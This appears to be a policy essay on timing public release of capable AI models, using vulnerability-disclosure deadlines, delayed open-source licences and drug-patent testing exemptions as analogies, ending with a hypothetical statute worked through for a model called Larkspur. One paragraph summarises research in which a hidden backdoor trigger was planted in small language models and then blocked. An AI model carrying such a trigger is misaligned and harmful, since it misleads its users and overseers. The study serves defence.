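Later that month the team dropped the grace period and stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw was fixed. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and that this delay would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. With AI, the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, so it could no longer negotiate over each one. Attackers could also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days of secrecy had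 little value.

Silvanovich shortened the deadline gradually because software companies warned that some would give up on a deadline they could not meet. They also feared having to fix the reported flaws before more serious ones.

Anthropic is cutting its 90-day disclosure limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says this is because a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

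If repairs were unfinished when the delay ended, releasing an AI model would do more harm than publishing a single unfixed software flaw. Project Zero argues that publishing such a flaw helps attackers little, because a flaw is usually only one part of a working attack. A capable AI model would give them a tool for finding many flaws. This strengthens the case for a short extension when an important repair is nearly ready.

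### A model of the best deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how a deadline speeds up repairs. A public body decides to disclose a flaw at time T, and the software company then chooses the time τ at which it releases a patch. In simplified form, the company minimises

C(τ) + s·L(τ, T).

C is the cost of making the patch, which falls if the company takes longer. L is the loss that attacks cause to the company's customers, and s is the share of that loss the company bears. The public body counts the whole loss, so it minimises C + L. Since s is less than one, a company without a deadline patches later than is best for society. Disclosure gives the company a reason to hurry by making an unpatched flaw more costly.

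Suppose a patch costs $450,000 if the company takes 45 days and $225,000 if it takes 90, with cost inversely proportional to time. Until the patch comes out, attackers who find the flaw themselves cost customers $10,000 a day, and the company bears a quarter of that. A patch on day 45 minimizes the total cost to society, but the company minimizes its cost by waiting until day 90. Suppose the public body then discloses the flaw on day 45, which raises customers' losses to $50,000 a day. Each further day would cost the company $12,500 as its share of those losses and save it at most $10,000 on the patch, so it patches on day 45.

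Arora and colleagues also found that a longer deadline does not always produce a better patch. If users can protect themselves in some other way, disclosing a flaw before the patch is ready can be the best option.

Commey points out that giving defenders early access to an AI model has the same structure, except that attackers search for a substitute instead of the flaw. However, the deadline puts pressure on a software company through the losses the company bears. A volunteer who maintains free software bears almost none of the users' losses, so s is close to zero and a deadline adds little pressure. Money or help with writing patches would do more.

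### Extensions and milestones

Project Zero's figures support short extensions. Companies had not fixed 298 flaws by day 90, but they fixed 80 percent of these within the next 14 days. The team stopped granting extensions because it had too many flaws to negotiate over, whereas an AI agency would need to decide only a few requests for each model.

Extensions also need a firm limit. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, but reserves a general right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. In November 2026 Anthropic said some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. An agency with the same freedom could hold back an AI model indefinitely by repeatedly extending the delay. A statute should therefore cap the total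 extension and treat an unanswered extension request as refused.

A milestone best fits the delay's purpose of getting repairs installed, but defenders might take years to reach it. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software by 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 percent. If the law required patches for 90 percent of those flaws and maintainers kept up the same pace, the delay would last another 3.3 years. This estimate is rough because many of the reports were recent, and some may be false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check.

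Anthropic counts patches that maintainers have released, which users may not have installed. Willis (2025) of Project Zero notes that a flaw is fixed for a user only once the update is on their device. Project Zero often can't tell when that happens. It gives the date when the first user's device got protection as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws it lists as resolved in 2026. A milestone would therefore work better as evidence for an extension than as the condition for ending the delay.

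### When an equal open model appears

Project Zero may publish a flaw early if someone else has already made the details public. By the same reasoning, a delay on an AI capability could end early once a comparable model is publicly available. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a six-month delay could easily outlast its usefulness, with excluded defenders still waiting after attackers can download a substitute.

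The developer should have to show that an open model matches the delayed model on the abilities that caused the delay, because a similar average score could hide a gap like Kimi K3's in the Chrome tests. The agency should run the tests itself and give the open model good tools and enough attempts. It should also consider who has the hardware to run the open model.

Early expiry could also reward a developer for poor security. If thieves published the developer's weights, an equally capable open model would exist, so the delay would end and the developer could start selling. Continuing the delay would not get the weights back, so the law should instead fine negligent developers more than they would profit from launching early.

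### Licences that become open source

Some software companies set a date for giving up their exclusive rights. The database company MariaDB introduced the Business Source License in 2016. It lets anyone read and change a program's code but restricts commercial use until a date stated in the licence, when that version automatically becomes open source. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024) lists 16 well-known projects with delays of roughly two to five years, half of them exactly four years. The software company Sentry published a similar licence in 2023 that makes code open source after two years.

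Schoen and colleagues do not count how many of these promises companies have kept, but their examples with fixed periods are encouraging. The owners of Qt, a toolkit for building desktop programs, promised open versions within 12 months and generally released them sooner. The maker of Ghostscript, which processes documents for printing, released open versions after about a year and later dropped the delay. The website captnemo.in publishes a feed of versions that have become open. Promises that depend on a condition, such as raising enough money, are less reliable. The best-known project on the list, Terraform, adopted its four-year licence in August 2023, so no version under it can become open before August 2027.

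A delay may end on schedule and still be of little use to the public, because only the old version opens. The database project Materialize updates its licence every day, so the date when its newest code becomes open source is always four years away. If an AI delay likewise restarted with every version, the public could get older models on time but never the current one.

These licences can convert automatically because users already have the code, whereas an AI developer would still have to choose to release its model.

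### What people may prepare during the delay

In 1983 the generic company Bolar wanted to copy Dalmane, Roche's sleeping pill, whose patent was due to expire in January 1984. Bolar imported five kilograms of the active ingredient and began the tests that the FDA required. Roche sued and won in *Roche v. Bolar*, because even limited testing for a commercial purpose infringed the patent. Bolar had argued that making generic companies wait to start their tests would lengthen Roche's monopoly, but the judges told it to take that argument to Congress.

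The US Hatch-Waxman Act lets companies make and use a patented drug without infringing the patent, for purposes reasonably related to winning regulatory approval. The EU adopted a similar exemption in 2004.

Canada went further and let generic companies manufacture and store their copies during the last six months of a patent. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel upheld Canada's testing exemption but rejected the one for stockpiling.

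An AI law could draw a similar line:

- The developer may have outsiders test the safeguards, prepare its computers and sign up customers.
- Rivals may train and test equivalent models.
- Companies that plan to host an open model may receive its technical description and hardware requirements, so that they can adapt their software.
- Nobody may distribute the weights in advance, even in encrypted form.

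The ban on advance copies matters more than the one on stockpiling drugs. Stealing a few boxes of tablets leaves most patients waiting, but a single leaked copy of the weights, or a leaked key to an encrypted copy, could end the delay for everyone.

### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring a laboratory that deploys a frontier model to publish the weights of a small "analog" one to three months later, so that outside researchers have a model to work with sooner. The analog would be trained on the same data and on the large model's answers, and would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters.

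The lag would give the laboratory time to look for dangerous behaviour in the large model and strengthen its safeguards before publishing a smaller analog. Three months is still short enough for outside research to be useful while the large model is new. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an eight-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model.

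The proposal depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a change to its internal activity that blocked the trigger. When they transferred the change to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent. In a second experiment, researchers transferred similar changes to a model with 8 billion parameters, but Kimi K3 is 350 times larger than that. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models.

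An analog could also be dangerous. At the 5 percent limit, an analog of Kimi K3 would have 140 billion parameters. Analogs should therefore have to pass the same tests as any other model before release. If an analog passed, researchers without access to the large model could use it to prepare during the delay.

### One statute applied to one model

Suppose a law sets these rules for Larkspur, the hypothetical model used earlier:

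- The public gets hosted access six months after the evaluation is complete and selected defenders have access. The developer may publish the weights after a year.
- Defenders may request one extension of hosted access, of up to 60 days, at least 30 days before the delay ends. They must name the unfinished repairs and give a completion date. The agency has 14 days to answer, and silence means refusal.
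- The developer may request early expiry if an equal open model appears. The agency has 21 days to test the open model, and silence leaves the end date unchanged.
- For hosted access, the open model must match Larkspur on most of the agency's tests. For the weights, which nobody can recall, it must match on all of them.

Events then unfold as follows:

1. 29 March 2027: the agency completes its evaluation.
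2. 12 April: selected defenders get access. Public hosted access is due on 12 October and the weights on 12 April 2028.
3. 10 September: a group of hospitals requests more time to install repairs for nine flaws in the software that controls drug pumps. The patches exist, but the hospitals have to update each pump by hand.
4. 24 September: the agency grants 45 days, which moves hosted access to 26 November.
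5. 20 October: a foreign developer publishes the weights of a rival model, Tamarack. Larkspur's developer requests early expiry the next day.
6. 8 November: the agency finds that Tamarack matches Larkspur on every test except the hardest simulated network. It ends the delay on hosted access with a week's notice.
7. 15 November: Larkspur opens to the public, 11 days before the extended date. Its weights must still wait until April.

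Larkspur would have opened on 12 October if the agency had ignored the hospitals' request, and the date would have stayed at 26 November if the agency had ignored only the developer's.

By 15 November the hospitals have installed repairs for seven of the nine flaws. Larkspur would have opened before they had installed any of them if the delay had ended on a fixed date without extensions. If the delay could end only after all nine repairs, Larkspur would still be closed, even though attackers have been able to download Tamarack for almost four weeks.
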